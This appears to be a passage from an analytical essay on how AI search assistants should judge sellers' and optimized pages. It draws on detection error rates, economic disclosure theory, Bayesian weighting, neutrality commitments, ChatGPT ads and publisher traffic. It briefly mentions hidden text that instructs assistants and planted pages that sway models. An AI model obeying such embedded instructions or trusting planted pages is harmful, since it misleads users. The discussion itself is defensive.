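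An author's history can help too. An account that has promoted unrelated businesses, as the Chinese firm's accounts had, deserves some doubt. But a new account may belong to an honest first-time reviewer, and a seller can acquire an old one. A site's good record is also weak evidence about a page that anyone could have posted there, such as Liu and colleagues' false articles on YouTube and Medium.

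### Why good pages resemble optimized ones

Suppose a chair maker wants AI assistants to cite its page, so it adds the measured seat depth and the results of a real durability test, links to the laboratory's report and divides the page into clear sections. As Li and colleagues point out, such a rewrite contains no falsehood or hidden command for a filter to find, and the features it adds are also signs of a good page. A careful reviewer who never thought about AI assistants might have written the same page. A detector that reads only the text must give identical texts the same score, whatever the writers intended.

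Detectors can still do better than chance because current optimization methods leave recognizable patterns in a text. Those patterns may change once sellers know what a detector looks for. None of the methods in GEO-BENCH was designed to get past the judge, so the judge may catch a smaller share of pages from sellers who adapt.

Researchers also differ on what a detector should find. Chu and colleagues count a page as optimized if someone applied an optimization method to it, even if every word is true. A perfect detector by that standard would flag the chair maker's improved page. Yu and colleagues instead treat smoother or simpler wording as legitimate, and their system flagged only 1.7% of such rewrites. Their standard is closer to what an assistant needs, but catching the made-up statistic would still require a separate check.

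### How many flagged pages are honest

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the pages it flags. Suppose it catches 90% of manipulated pages and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. Among 1,000 pages, the result depends on how many are manipulated:

| Manipulated pages | Caught | Honest pages flagged | Share of flagged pages that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 31% |
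| 50 | 45 | 95 | 68% |

Both rows use the same detector, but the second has fewer manipulated pages to catch and more honest ones to flag by mistake. A search for the best office chair may return a mix of pages like the first row's, while a search for the history of the office chair may return a mix closer to the second's, or one with even fewer manipulated pages.

A lower false positive rate greatly reduces the share of honest pages among those flagged. In tests by Yu and colleagues, detection caught about 93% of manipulated pages and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 pages were manipulated, about 46 pages would be flagged correctly and 11 wrongly, so about 20% of the flagged pages would be honest. If only 10 were manipulated, more than half of the flagged pages would be honest.

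Flagging a page only when two signals agree can also help. If two detectors like the one in the table made mistakes independently, both would flag only 1% of honest pages but still 81% of manipulated ones. With 50 manipulated pages, the share of flagged pages that are honest would fall from 68% to 19%. But real detectors often make the same mistakes. For example, an honest page polished by a language model could trigger both an AI-text detector and a judge of style.

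### Exclusion or closer reading

An assistant is justified in excluding a page when it finds a specific fault that someone else could confirm, such as hidden text that instructs the assistant or a quotation that doesn't appear in its supposed source. A single wrong figure may be an honest mistake, so it justifies dropping the claim before dropping the page. The assistant can also exclude near-copies of a page, as long as it keeps one copy.

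The other signals only show that a page resembles pages that are often manipulated. Persuasive writing, a poor fit with other pages, a new site or a declared commercial interest: any one of these is reason to check the page's main claims or look for an independent source. The AI-written label is weaker evidence still, since a sixth of what assistants already cite has it, including some text on government sites. An assistant should exclude a page for high perplexity only when the text is gibberish, because unusual prose may just be the writer's own style.

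Base rates matter much less if the assistant reads flagged pages more closely than if it excludes them. In the second row of the table, it would read 140 pages more closely and could find most of the 45 manipulated ones. If it excluded all 140, it would lose 95 honest pages, some of them probably from small publishers with few other ways to be found. As a middle option, an operator can demote a flagged page and record the reason, as Yu and colleagues do, so that the page's owner can contest the decision.

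## Weighing a source that has something to sell

An assistant that reads a chair maker's page closely still has to decide how much of it to believe, because the maker knows more about the chair than anyone else but also wants to sell it. The assistant could demote any page that looks optimized, ignore who wrote the page and judge only the content, or treat the writer's commercial interest as evidence about how the writer chose the facts. The last policy works best, but it is the hardest to apply.

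### Three policies for a seller's page

Demoting pages that look optimized is easy to automate and makes optimization less profitable, but it also demotes good pages, which often look optimized too. Martinez warns that a strict filter against promotion may penalize small publishers that describe their products honestly, while a lenient one favours companies that can publish in bulk. A famous brand can survive demotion because reviewers write about it, whereas a small furniture maker's own page may be the only one about its chair. Demotion also misses sellers who pose as satisfied customers on forums.

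Judging only the content is attractive in principle. The depth of a chair's seat doesn't depend on who reports it, and dismissing a claim because of its source is a familiar fallacy. Models may already tend to judge by content. Martinez describes experiments by Wan and colleagues in which models had to answer from conflicting pages. The models strongly favoured pages that addressed the question directly, and often gave this more weight than signs people use to judge credibility, such as scientific references or a neutral tone.

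This policy fails when a page is accurate but one-sided. Suppose a maker lists ten correct facts about its chair but omits that the armrests loosen within a year and that short people can't reach the backrest. Every sentence would pass a fact-check, but the reader would still misjudge the chair. Wen and colleagues make a similar point about technical defences that filter out false or malicious text, arguing that commercial optimization often works through accurate content that breaks no rule.

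*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a buyer a chart on which one model has a lower projected lifetime cost, including fuel. The chart may be correct, but the buyer is seeing it because the salesman chose to show it.

An assistant that treats motive as evidence accounts for that choice. The maker's interest gives little reason to doubt the seat depth, but good reason to doubt that the ten facts are typical of everything the maker knows. Economists worked out the theory behind this in the early 1980s. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of their models into two families. In one, the informed party can withhold facts but can't lie about them. In the other, nobody can check the message, so the informed party can claim anything.

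### Praise that costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's report in a way that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. The receiver can learn more when the two parties' preferences are more similar.

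Suppose a chair's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The assistant makes its best estimate from the seller's message, and the seller wants that estimate to be 10 points too high. The assistant can't trust an exact rating, because every seller would inflate it.

Two grades can work, though: "basic" for chairs below 30 and "good" for the rest. The assistant then estimates 15 for a basic chair and 65 for a good one. A seller whose chair is worth exactly 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from both estimates, so that seller has no preference. Sellers of worse chairs do better by admitting "basic", because 65 is even further above the estimate they want.

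If sellers wanted to exaggerate by only 1 point, their messages could reliably distinguish up to seven grades. If they wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the assistant could learn nothing from their messages.

Chair makers usually want buyers to think as highly of a chair as possible, however good it is. TheQuote "the best chair for back pain" on a maker's own page therefore carries almost no information. Advice about fit can be more informative, because a maker that pays for return shipping loses money on every buyer whom the chair doesn't suit. A maker's admission that a chair is wrong for people over 190 cm is also credible, unless it steers them towards a more expensive model.

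### Facts that a buyer can check

Sellers have less room to deceive when buyers can verify their claims. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The buyer can count the apples later, so the seller can't lie about the number but can be vague or leave the box unlabeled.

A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". Likewise, the buyer should read "at least six" as exactly six. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best by writing the exact number.

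Similarly, if nearly every chair maker publishes a weight limit and one doesn't, an assistant can infer that the unpublished limit is probably low.

Grossman contrasts such facts with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which isn't detailed enough for anyone to check. When a quality is hard to verify, a seller can offer a warranty instead, if buyers can easily see when the product breaks. A ten-year warranty costs the maker of a flimsy chair more than it costs the maker of a sturdy one, so the assistant can treat it as evidence of durability. The warranty means little, though, if it comes from a website that may not exist in ten years.

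Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result about full disclosure, then added a limit that fits web pages well: the salesman has many facts, but the buyer can take in only a few. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

Suppose a maker has ten test scores for its chair, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, and publishes three: 9.0, 8.5 and 8.0. A reader who averages the published scores gets 8.5. A reader who knows that the maker picked the best three will assume that the other seven lie between 0 and 8, with an average of about 4. The estimate for all ten is then

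(9.0 + 8.5 + 8.0 + 7 × 4) / 10 = 5.35

Before seeing the page, the reader would have expected an average of 5. Three excellent and entirely true scores have barely changed the picture.

Silence is harder to interpret in practice, because Milgrom's full-disclosure result requires that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. A small maker may have nothing to hide because it never paid for a durability test. The search tool may also have returned only part of the page. The assistant should draw a conclusion from a missing fact only if the maker is sure to know it, other makers usually publish it, and the assistant can't find it elsewhere on the maker's site.

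Human readers often don't infer that a missing fact is probably unfavorable. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which one player could disclose private information to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many of the other players were not skeptical enough about the silence. An assistant can therefore help many readers by pointing out a missing fact they would have overlooked.

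*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) found that competing sellers generally do not fill the gaps in each other's information if the person deciding is unsophisticated or poorly informed. That person needs less skill and knowledge when the sellers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

Two chair makers compete for the same buyer, so one may well publish a test showing that the other's armrests are loose. But both want the user to buy a chair, so neither gains by mentioning that a cushion or a physiotherapist might do more for the user's back. An assistant could read every maker's page without learning this.

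### The chair in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how far each kind of praise should move an assistant. Suppose 20% of office chairs are among the best of their kind, and the assistant knows nothing else about a particular chair. After it finds some piece of evidence, the chance that the chair is among the best is

0.2 × a / (0.2 × a + 0.8 × b)

where a is the probability of finding that evidence if the chair is among the best, and b is the probability if it isn't. All the numbers below are invented.

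| What the assistant finds | Probability if the chair is among the best | Probability if it isn't | Chance that the chair is among the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent tester praises it | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| An independent tester doesn't praise it | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| The maker praises it | 99% | 95% | 21% |
| The maker doesn't praise it | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| The maker quotes a good review, and five testers reviewed the chair | 99.0% | 41.0% | 38% |
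| An apparent tester praises it, with a 30% chance of being the maker in disguise | 71.7% | 35.5% | 34% |

The tester's praise triples the chance, whereas the maker's praise hardly changes it. The maker may be sincere, but it would have praised the chair anyway. This result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If makers praised only 80% of their lesser chairs, their praise would raise the chance to just 24%.

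The quoted review is the most interesting case because the review itself is honest and independent. If five testers each have a 10% chance of liking a mediocre chair, there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one of them will like it. The maker will quote that tester's review. This selection reduces the value of a genuine review from 60% to 38%, and the assistant can recover the difference by looking up the other four reviews.

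The last row shows that this policy is weakest when the assistant can't be sure who wrote a page. Even a 10% chance that the tester is really the maker would lower the figure from 60% to 46%. An assistant therefore learns a lot from testers with a name, a record and a published method, and less from an anonymous comment, even an honest one.

Counting copied reviews as independent tests causes a larger error. A tester is six times as likely to praise one of the best chairs as any other chair. If five testers independently praise a chair, the odds that it is one of the best rise from 1:4 to 6⁵:4, a probability of 99.95%. If one tester praises it and other pages copy the review, the probability is 60%, however many copies there are. Praise from a second independent tester would raise it to 90%. Counting copies as tests may partly explain why planted pages that agreed with one another swayed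 so many models in the test by Chen, Ren and colleagues.

An assistant doesn't have figures for these probabilities, and making them up would give its answer false precision. But it can follow the ordering without calculating anything.

### From the search results to an answer

Suppose a user asks which office chair is best for back pain, and the assistant's search returns ten pages. Two come from ErgoChair, the invented maker from the example by Wen and colleagues: a product page and a list of the best chairs with its own at the top. A rival called Tarn, also invented, has a product page. Four review sites praise the ErgoChair. The other three pages are a consumer magazine's test of twelve chairs, a hospital's guide to back pain and a forum thread. The assistant could proceed like this:

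1. **Split the question into claims.** The user is asking several things at once: whether a chair can help with back pain, which features matter, which chairs have them and how well those chairs last. One source rarely has good evidence on all of these.
2. **Use the maker for price and specifications.** ErgoChair's product page is the best source for the current price, seat depth, weight limit and warranty. A buyer can check all of them, and a review may be out of date.
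3. **Seek independent evidence on quality.** The magazine can compare comfort, and the hospital can advise on back pain. A source needs to be independent only on the point in question. A hospital that offers physiotherapy has an interest in recommending it, but it doesn't care which chair the user buys.
4. **Count origins instead of pages.** The four review sites share whole phrases with an ErgoChair announcement, and none describes a test. With ErgoChair's own two pages, they make six pages with one origin.
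5. **Search again when sources conflict.** The review sites call the armrests solid, while people on the forum complain that they loosen. A majority vote would side with the maker's copies. The assistant instead searches for a long-term test and finds the magazine's follow-up, in which the ErgoChair's armrests had loosened after a year.
6. **Say what is missing.** Neither the magazine nor the hospital has measured whether either chair reduces pain, and the user should know that.

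The answer might then read:

> No chair is proven to relieve back pain. The hospital guide recommends changing position often and seeing a physiotherapist if the pain persists. If you need a new chair, the Tarn is the safer choice because it came first in a magazine's test of twelve chairs. The ErgoChair came third, and its armrests had loosened after a year. It may still suit you better if you are short, because the makers say its seat lowers to 40 cm and the Tarn's to 45 cm. The ErgoChair costs $420 and the Tarn $510. Many sites call the ErgoChair the best chair for back pain, but the ones I found repeat the company's announcement. I found no independent test of whether either chair reduces pain.

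The answer names a chair, and each qualification could change the decision, though a user who just wanted to know which chair to buy might find it too hedged. A short person might choose differently because of the seat depth, and someone with lasting pain might not buy a chair at all.

The procedure takes extra searches and time, so the effort should depend on the stakes. If the user asks only for the ErgoChair's price, the maker's page is enough. For a question about a medicine, one independent test may be too little.

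If the magazine had never tested the ErgoChair, the only statements about its quality would come from people with something to sell and from forum posters the assistant can't identify. The assistant should still report the chair's specifications and warranty and add that it found no independent test. If it left out untested products, users wouldn't hear about new ones from small makers. The user can then decide whether the lower price is worth the risk.

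### Telling the user who is selling

In the answer above, the wording shows which facts come from the makers. Wen and colleagues propose a more systematic approach, in which assistants add a clear marker when the evidence or framing of an answer reflects a material commercial connection. Only clear signs of a declared interest, such as affiliate links or machine-readable statements of funding, would trigger the marker. Operators would tune the trigger on labeled examples so that assistants rarely add the marker by mistake. They would also publish the trigger's error rates and adjust it as sellers change tactics. Wen and colleagues also want lawmakers to clarify that hidden commercial influence in an answer can count as deceptive marketing.

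The marker would apply whether the commercial source supports a key claim or merely appears in the context. Pages that an assistant reads but doesn't cite can still shape its answer, so it makes sense to include them. But almost any product search will return at least one page with affiliate links. If nearly every shopping answer has the marker, users will learn to ignore it. A note beside the claim that the commercial source supports would be more informative.

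Wen and colleagues also present the case against labels. Any yes-or-no label will miss some cases and wrongly flag others. A label can make people trust a source less, largely regardless of its accuracy. On this view, operators should fight manipulation through their ranking systems rather than labels in the answers.

They reply that unreliable labels are a reason to use labels sparingly, but that commercial influence should still be disclosed. They would add a brief note that a commercial connection doesn't make a claim wrong. They also want operators to test different wordings and placements on users and measure whether users understand the connection and look for alternatives.

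The reply addresses the concern about wrong labels better than the concern about lost trust. An accurate affiliate-link label can still make readers doubt an honest test. And because only declared interests are labeled, a covert seller's forum post would have no label and might look neutral by comparison.

The assistant would probably help users by stating what a source's commercial interest affects. Suppose a reviewer earns the same commission on each of three chairs. The reviewer has little reason to favour one of them but some reason to recommend buying a chair, and the assistant can explain that in a sentence. Only experiments like those Wen and colleagues propose could show whether users would read such a sentence as intended.

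### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behavior the company wants from its models, classes search results, documents and the output of software tools as "conversational inputs". Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, the businesses that deploy it and users, but not from these inputs. If a chair maker's page contains an instruction to recommend its chair, Claude should treat the instruction as information about the page and not as a command.

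In the same passage, Anthropic asks Claude to use good judgment about the claims in such material. Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, while showing "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". Anthropic doesn't define "low-quality" or "unreliable" there or explain how much skepticism is appropriate.

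That wording fits content farms better than a chair maker's site, which may be well made and accurate in everything it states and still leave out every drawback. A closer match is the request that Claude be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. Applied to search results, this would mean reporting the maker's specifications fairly without adopting its sales pitch.

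On its web page for *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude but warns that the model's behavior might not always reflect it. The passage is therefore evidence of what Anthropic wants, but only experiments can show how Claude treats a seller's page.

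## Neutrality between sources and fairness to publishers

People can mean different things when they say an assistant should be neutral. A user wants to know that nobody paid for the recommendation. A small chair maker wants the assistant to judge its page by the same rules as a famous brand's. A magazine that tests chairs wants as many citations as a rival whose tests are just as good. An assistant can't fully satisfy all of them, and the conflicts are easier to see when each demand is stated in a form that an outsider could test.

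### Four meanings of neutrality

| Meaning | Testable statement |
|---|---|
| No stake | The company that makes the assistant earns the same whichever page the assistant cites. |
| Same standard | Two pages with equal evidence, whose owners have equal interests in the answer, get equal treatment whoever the owners are. |
| No presentation effect | A page's citation rate stays the same when its wording or layout changes and its facts don't. |
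| Equal exposure | Over many answers, the assistant cites equally good publishers equally often. |

An assistant that applies the same standard to every source can trust a tester's praise more than a maker's, but it must discount every maker's praise, including praise from a famous brand or the assistant's own maker. Google's assistant, for example, would have to treat a YouTube video like a similar video on a rival's site. Current models probably fail this standard for products, since revealing a brand's name changed their choices even when the facts stayed the same.

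An assistant can't reward clear writing and also keep presentation from affecting which pages it cites. Suppose one version of a chair maker's page says "The seat lowers to 45 cm", and another puts the same number in the middle of a long paragraph about design. An assistant that prefers the first version is less likely to misread the page, and it gives makers a reason to write clearly. A sensible test would therefore allow presentation changes to affect citations if they help a reader find or check a fact, and count only the effects of other changes as bias. A more confident tone doesn't help readers check facts, so it shouldn't win citations, but it did in all six models that Vishwakarma and colleagues tested.

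Always citing the best page conflicts with giving publishers equal exposure. Suppose two magazines test the same chairs, and a careful judge would score their articles 91 and 90 out of 100. An assistant that always cites the better article would cite only the first magazine, although a one-point lead may be a measurement error. Alternating between the two would still give users almost equally good sources. But if the scores were 91 and 60, alternating would give half of the users a much worse source.

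A standard that applies equally to everyone can still produce unequal exposure. For example, an assistant might recommend only chairs that an independent laboratory has tested. The test costs as much for a workshop that sells 500 chairs a year as for a brand that sells 500,000. If the workshop can't afford it, the assistant never recommends its chair, however good it is.

An assistant can follow the same standard strictly, because users lose nothing when it ignores who owns a page, except for what the owner's interest suggests about the content. Users also benefit when the assistant has no stake in which sources it chooses, though this is harder to maintain if publishers are paid. Giving publishers equal exposure makes sense only when their pages are nearly equal in quality.

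### OpenAI's commitment about its own revenue

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its section "No other objectives" forbids a model to pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers" as a goal. The rule has the highest level of authority, so no instruction to the model can override it, whether it comes from a user, a business that builds on the model, or OpenAI itself.

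In the example given, a user on ChatGPT's free plan is curious about upgrading but short of money, and mostly needs coding hints and help with emails. A good answer compares the plans and adds that the free plan may be enough, while a bad answer tells the user to upgrade. The model may still recommend a paid plan if it clearly suits the user's goals and circumstances.

For sources, the rule means ChatGPT shouldn't prefer a page because OpenAI profits from it. The rule doesn't stop other businesses from using the model to promote themselves. In another example from the Model Spec, a store instructs its assistant not to bring up other stores and to steer customers towards the store's own products, and the model complies. ErgoChair could run a shopping assistant that recommends only ErgoChairs. Such an assistant is much like a salesperson in a shop, as long as customers know whose assistant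 it is.

The search tool could be a less obvious source of bias. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec describes the model, not the entire product. If a search tool ranked a business partner's pages higher, a model that gave no weight to revenue would still cite them more often. OpenAI promises never to use its own instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, but it admits that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can produce unintended behavior.

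### Ads next to the answer

Advertising gives OpenAI a larger stake in what its users buy. In January 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would not accept money to influence ChatGPT's answers, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. On 9 February, OpenAI began testing ads in the United States with logged-in adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. It repeated that ads don't influence answers and added that it keeps conversations private from advertisers (OpenAI, 2026).

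ChatGPT's ad business grew quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the ads reach 89 countries and that OpenAI announced on 31 August that annualized revenue was $1 billion. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries to find matching ads, and a language model interprets the chat and nominates candidates. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) explains that auctions help decide which ads appear.

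OpenAI runs its ad system separately from the system that writes the answers. This keeps a failure in the ad system from delaying replies and should make it harder for an advertiser's bid to affect the text. But it doesn't prove that the answers are independent, because OpenAI trains the model that writes them and also earns the ad revenue.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model to put accuracy over profit if its maker trained it to generate advertising revenue. If conversations about shopping bring in more money than conversations about back exercises, a company could gain from a model that steers people towards shopping, even if no advertiser pays for a particular answer. OpenAI says it intends to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or time spent in the app, which rules this out if the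 company keeps to it.

Outsiders could compare how often answers name an advertiser in accounts with and without ads. The comparison would be imperfect because free and paid plans may use different models. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) studies who sees the ads, which is a separate question from whether the ads change the answers.

US advertising rules require a label on the ad itself. If a company secretly took payment to change its assistant's answers, the general ban on deceptive practices would probably apply, but it could be enforced only after someone noticed the influence.

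The boundary may also become harder for users to see. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let people chat with a business's agent after clicking its ad. Someone could ask ChatGPT about back pain, click an ErgoChair ad and continue the conversation with ErgoChair's agent.

### A fair chance to be found

Whatever an assistant's maker earns, publishers and sellers can reasonably ask for a fair chance to be found, accurate attribution, an explanation and a chance to appeal when an operator excludes them, and payment or traffic for work the assistant uses.

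Newcomers have the hardest time being found. In *The Discovery Gap*, Sharma (2026) randomly selected 112 products from the top 500 on the 2025 leaderboard of Product Hunt, a website where startups launch products and visitors vote on them. For each product, Sharma asked two AI systems three questions that named it, such as "Tell me about [name]", and seven about its category, such as "Recommend some new [category] products". The systems were GPT-4o-mini, a ChatGPT model used without web search, and Perplexity's Sonar, which searched the web.

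| | ChatGPT model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Answers containing the product's name, when the question named it | 99.4% | 94.3% |
| Answers containing the product's name, when the question named only the category | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| Products that appeared for at least one category question | 6 of 112 | 31 of 112 |

Sharma interprets the first row as recognition and reports a 30-to-1 gap for ChatGPT. But any answer containing the name counted as a success, even "I'm not familiar with [name]". Sharma also notes that products launched in 2025 can't be in the model's training data, so the model is very unlikely to have known nearly all of them. The 99.4% may mostly show that models repeat the name in the question.

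The low rates in the second row are more believable, but they don't show unfairness. If a category has 100 suitable products and an answer names eight, each product appears in 8% of answers on average, even if the selection is fair. The study would need to show that the systems choose worse products over better ones.

Its only evidence on this is indirect. Products with higher Product Hunt ratings appeared somewhat more often in Perplexity's answers, with a correlation of 0.19. The correlation with the number of other websites linking to the product was 0.32, so links account for about a tenth of the variation. With only 112 products, the difference between these correlations could be chance. A score for how well each product's website followed GEO advice had no significant relationship with visibility on either system. The score was crude and counted patterns such as percentage signs, but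 the result fits the earlier finding that rewriting a page helps little if the search doesn't return it.

Assistants cite pages that ordinary search users would rarely reach. Martinez cites an audit by Kirsten and colleagues in which 53% of the websites cited in Google's AI Overviews were missing from Google's top ten results, and 27% from the top 100. This is encouraging for small publishers, although obscure sites can also be of poor quality.

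Reliance on a few assistants creates another risk. Wen and colleagues point out that if one assistant changes its retrieval rules, the same sources can gain or lose visibility for a large share of users at once. A publisher that depends on that assistant could lose much of its audience overnight without changing a page.

### Strict filters and lax filters

An operator's filter for promotional pages can harm small sellers more than large ones, even when it applies the same standard to both. Suppose a strict filter wrongly removes 10% of honest pages. A workshop with one page about its chair then has a 10% chance of disappearing from the results. A brand with three pages disappears only if the filter removes all three, which has a 0.1% chance (0.1³) if the errors are independent. Pages from one company tend to share a style, so the brand's real risk is probably higher, but still below the workshop's.

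A lax filter also hurts the workshop by making the assistant less likely to read its page. If a competitor publishes 300 pages about the best office chair and the assistant picks ten of the 301 pages at random, it reads the workshop's page only 3.3% of the time. The workshop could publish 300 pages too, but then everyone would pay for pages with no new information for users.

Strict filters protect users from planted pages that can sell them a useless supplement, and users often lose little when a filter removes an honest page, because another page has the same facts. But strict filters can also hide new firms, which bring competition and lower prices, and users never learn what they missed. Which concern matters more depends on the question, so an assistant should filter more strictly when a user asks about supplements than when they ask about chairs.

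Limiting the number of pages from each company eases the conflict. If twenty companies compete and the assistant reads one page from each of ten, chosen at random, the workshop's chance of being read rises from 3.3% to 50%. The competitor could get around the limit by publishing under many names, so the assistant would need to recognize common owners. Martinez recommends judging a filter by its effects on source diversity and competition as well as by how much manipulation it stops. An operator could do this by reporting how many small publishers and how many large ones the filter wrongly removes.

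*Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) proposes that the platform award citations by rewarding factual substance that sources support and penalizing suspicious manipulation, so that writers gain more from adding evidence than polish. In simulations, this led to more substantive rewrites and better answers, and creators' overall exposure stayed within five percentage points in all nine settings. The simulations cover one platform and one group of creators. The reward could still favour established brands, because a workshop that nobody has tested might struggle to find supporting sources.

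### Accurate attribution

The claim to accurate attribution is the easiest to accept, because it benefits both users and publishers. If an assistant says a magazine named the ErgoChair the best chair when the magazine ranked it third, the error misleads the buyer and damages the magazine's reputation.

Such errors are common enough to matter. Martinez describes a 2023 audit by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang of four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. The engines' citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked 98,020 individual claims and found about 11% insufficiently supported. The two audits tested different products and used different measures, so they don't show whether attribution improved.

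Martinez wants publishers to be able to inspect and challenge wrong attributions. An operator could offer a form where the magazine links to the answer and to its own ranking. Checking the complaint would take little effort, but the operator would need to keep a record of what the assistant wrote, because the same question may produce a different answer the next day.

### Reasons and appeals

Wen and colleagues use the word contestability for the ability of affected people to understand and challenge how a system selects its recommendations. They suggest testing an assistant's interface for it:

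- Can users trace each claim to a passage that the assistant retrieved?
- Does the evidence come from several websites?
- Can users see the results of another, independently built search for the same question?

One proposal is to give users a short "Why this answer" panel and an "Alternative evidence" switch. Under the same proposal, regulators would require general descriptions of how an assistant decides which sources are eligible, which to drop and which to cite. The proponents argue that asking the assistant to explain itself isn't enough, because the same hidden process produces both the answer and the explanation.

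Citations are enough for a reader who wants to check a claim, but they don't help a publisher that the assistant left out.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed the browsing of 900 American adults for a month and found that they clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews. This weakens both the claim that citations are enough and the case for a panel, since people who don't open a link may not open a panel either. Journalists, regulators and excluded publishers are more likely to use one, and their complaints could lead to changes that benefit everyone.

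No operator could give every uncited publisher a reason, and in most cases the assistant simply chose another page. The wording of the question can also affect which pages are cited. When Wen and colleagues reworded 30 questions without changing their meaning, the set of websites the Gemini models cited changed for every question.

Notice and an appeal are reasonable when an operator blocks or demotes a website, because the decision can affect thousands of answers and the operator knows that it made it. Google already offers both for manual penalties in search. Explaining the decision could help cheats avoid detection, but the operator can reduce that risk by naming the fault, such as hidden text on a particular page, without revealing how its detector works. An honest owner whose site was hacked would then know what to fix.

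### Lost clicks

For about two decades, publishers let search engines use their content and got visitors in return. Those visitors brought advertising revenue, subscriptions and lasting relationships with readers, as Agarwal and Sen describe. AI summaries weaken that exchange because users can get the answer without visiting the page.

According to Pew Research Center data reported by Fortune (2025), 8% of Google users who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary result, half the rate of those who saw none. This doesn't prove that the summaries reduced clicks, because they may appear more often for questions that need no further reading.

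Agarwal and Sen ran an experiment in which a browser extension showed some participants Google's results with AI summaries and others the same results without them. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, an article from the Indian School of Business, reports that clicks on ordinary results fell by about 39.8% where summaries appeared. Searches that ended without a visit to any other website became about a third more likely.

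Publishers' total losses are smaller because many searches have no summary. Xu and colleagues tracked 55,393 trending searches over 40 days and found AI Overviews on 13.7% of them, and on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. If every summary removes 39.8% of clicks, trending searches would lose about 5% of their clicks on average, and those phrased as questions about 26%. Xu and colleagues also cite a survey of premium publishers, in which the median publisher's visits from Google search were down 10% on the previous year over eight weeks in mid-2025. That fall is between the two estimates, but other causes may have contributed to it.

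Losing 26% of its visits from search could lead a magazine to stop testing chairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test costs $10,000 and that a million people a year search for the answer by typing a question. Without summaries, 300,000 of them visit the magazine, and each visit brings in 4 cents, for a total of $12,000. With summaries on 64.7% of the searches, visits fall to about 223,000 and revenue to $8,910. If 1% of the summaries led to a click on a cited source, and every click went to the magazine, it would earn another $259 but still lose $831 on the test.

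ErgoChair earns money by selling chairs, so it would keep publishing whether or not buyers visited its website. An assistant that uses other people's work without sending them visitors or money may therefore find fewer independent tests over time, and relatively more promotion.

### Paying for what assistants use

*Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) models how losses like the magazine's could eventually hurt the search engine. In the model, creators compete with one another, and good content takes effort to produce. AI summaries improve the user's experience but take traffic away from creators, who may then put in less effort. Some users then leave, which reduces the search engine's long-term profit. The search engine can respond by citing sources in its summaries or by paying creators.

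In tests on real click data, the summaries reduced long-term profit, and citations or payments designed with the model could raise it in a range of realistic scenarios. These results depend on users leaving when quality falls. If they don't notice or have no good alternative, the search engine has little reason to pay. The model also optimizes payments for the search engine's profit, so they may be lower than publishers would consider fair.

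*Strategic Content Creation with Age of GenAI* (2025) models whether creators would share their work with an AI system. Creators and the AI system compete for users in proportion to their quality, and the system's quality depends on the work that creators share. The platform pays creators a fraction of its AI revenue.

Suppose two magazines each have a quality of 4 and compete for 1,000 visits worth $1 each. The AI system's quality is half the total quality of the work shared with it, and the platform divides its payment equally among the magazines that share their work. These numbers and rules are invented for simplicity.

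| Who shares | Each magazine's visits | AI system's visits | Each sharing magazine's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 500 | 0 | – |
| One | 400 | 200 | $400 + $200ρ |
| Both | 333 | 333 | $333 + $167ρ |

If one magazine already shares, the other earns $400 by holding out and $333 + $167ρ by joining, so it joins only if ρ is at least 40%. If neither shares, the first to do so earns $400 + $200ρ instead of $500, so it shares only if ρ is at least 50%. Between 40% and 50%, each magazine would share only if it expected the other to do the same. A platform that offered 45% could therefore fail to get any content, even though both magazines would keep sharing at that rate once they had started.

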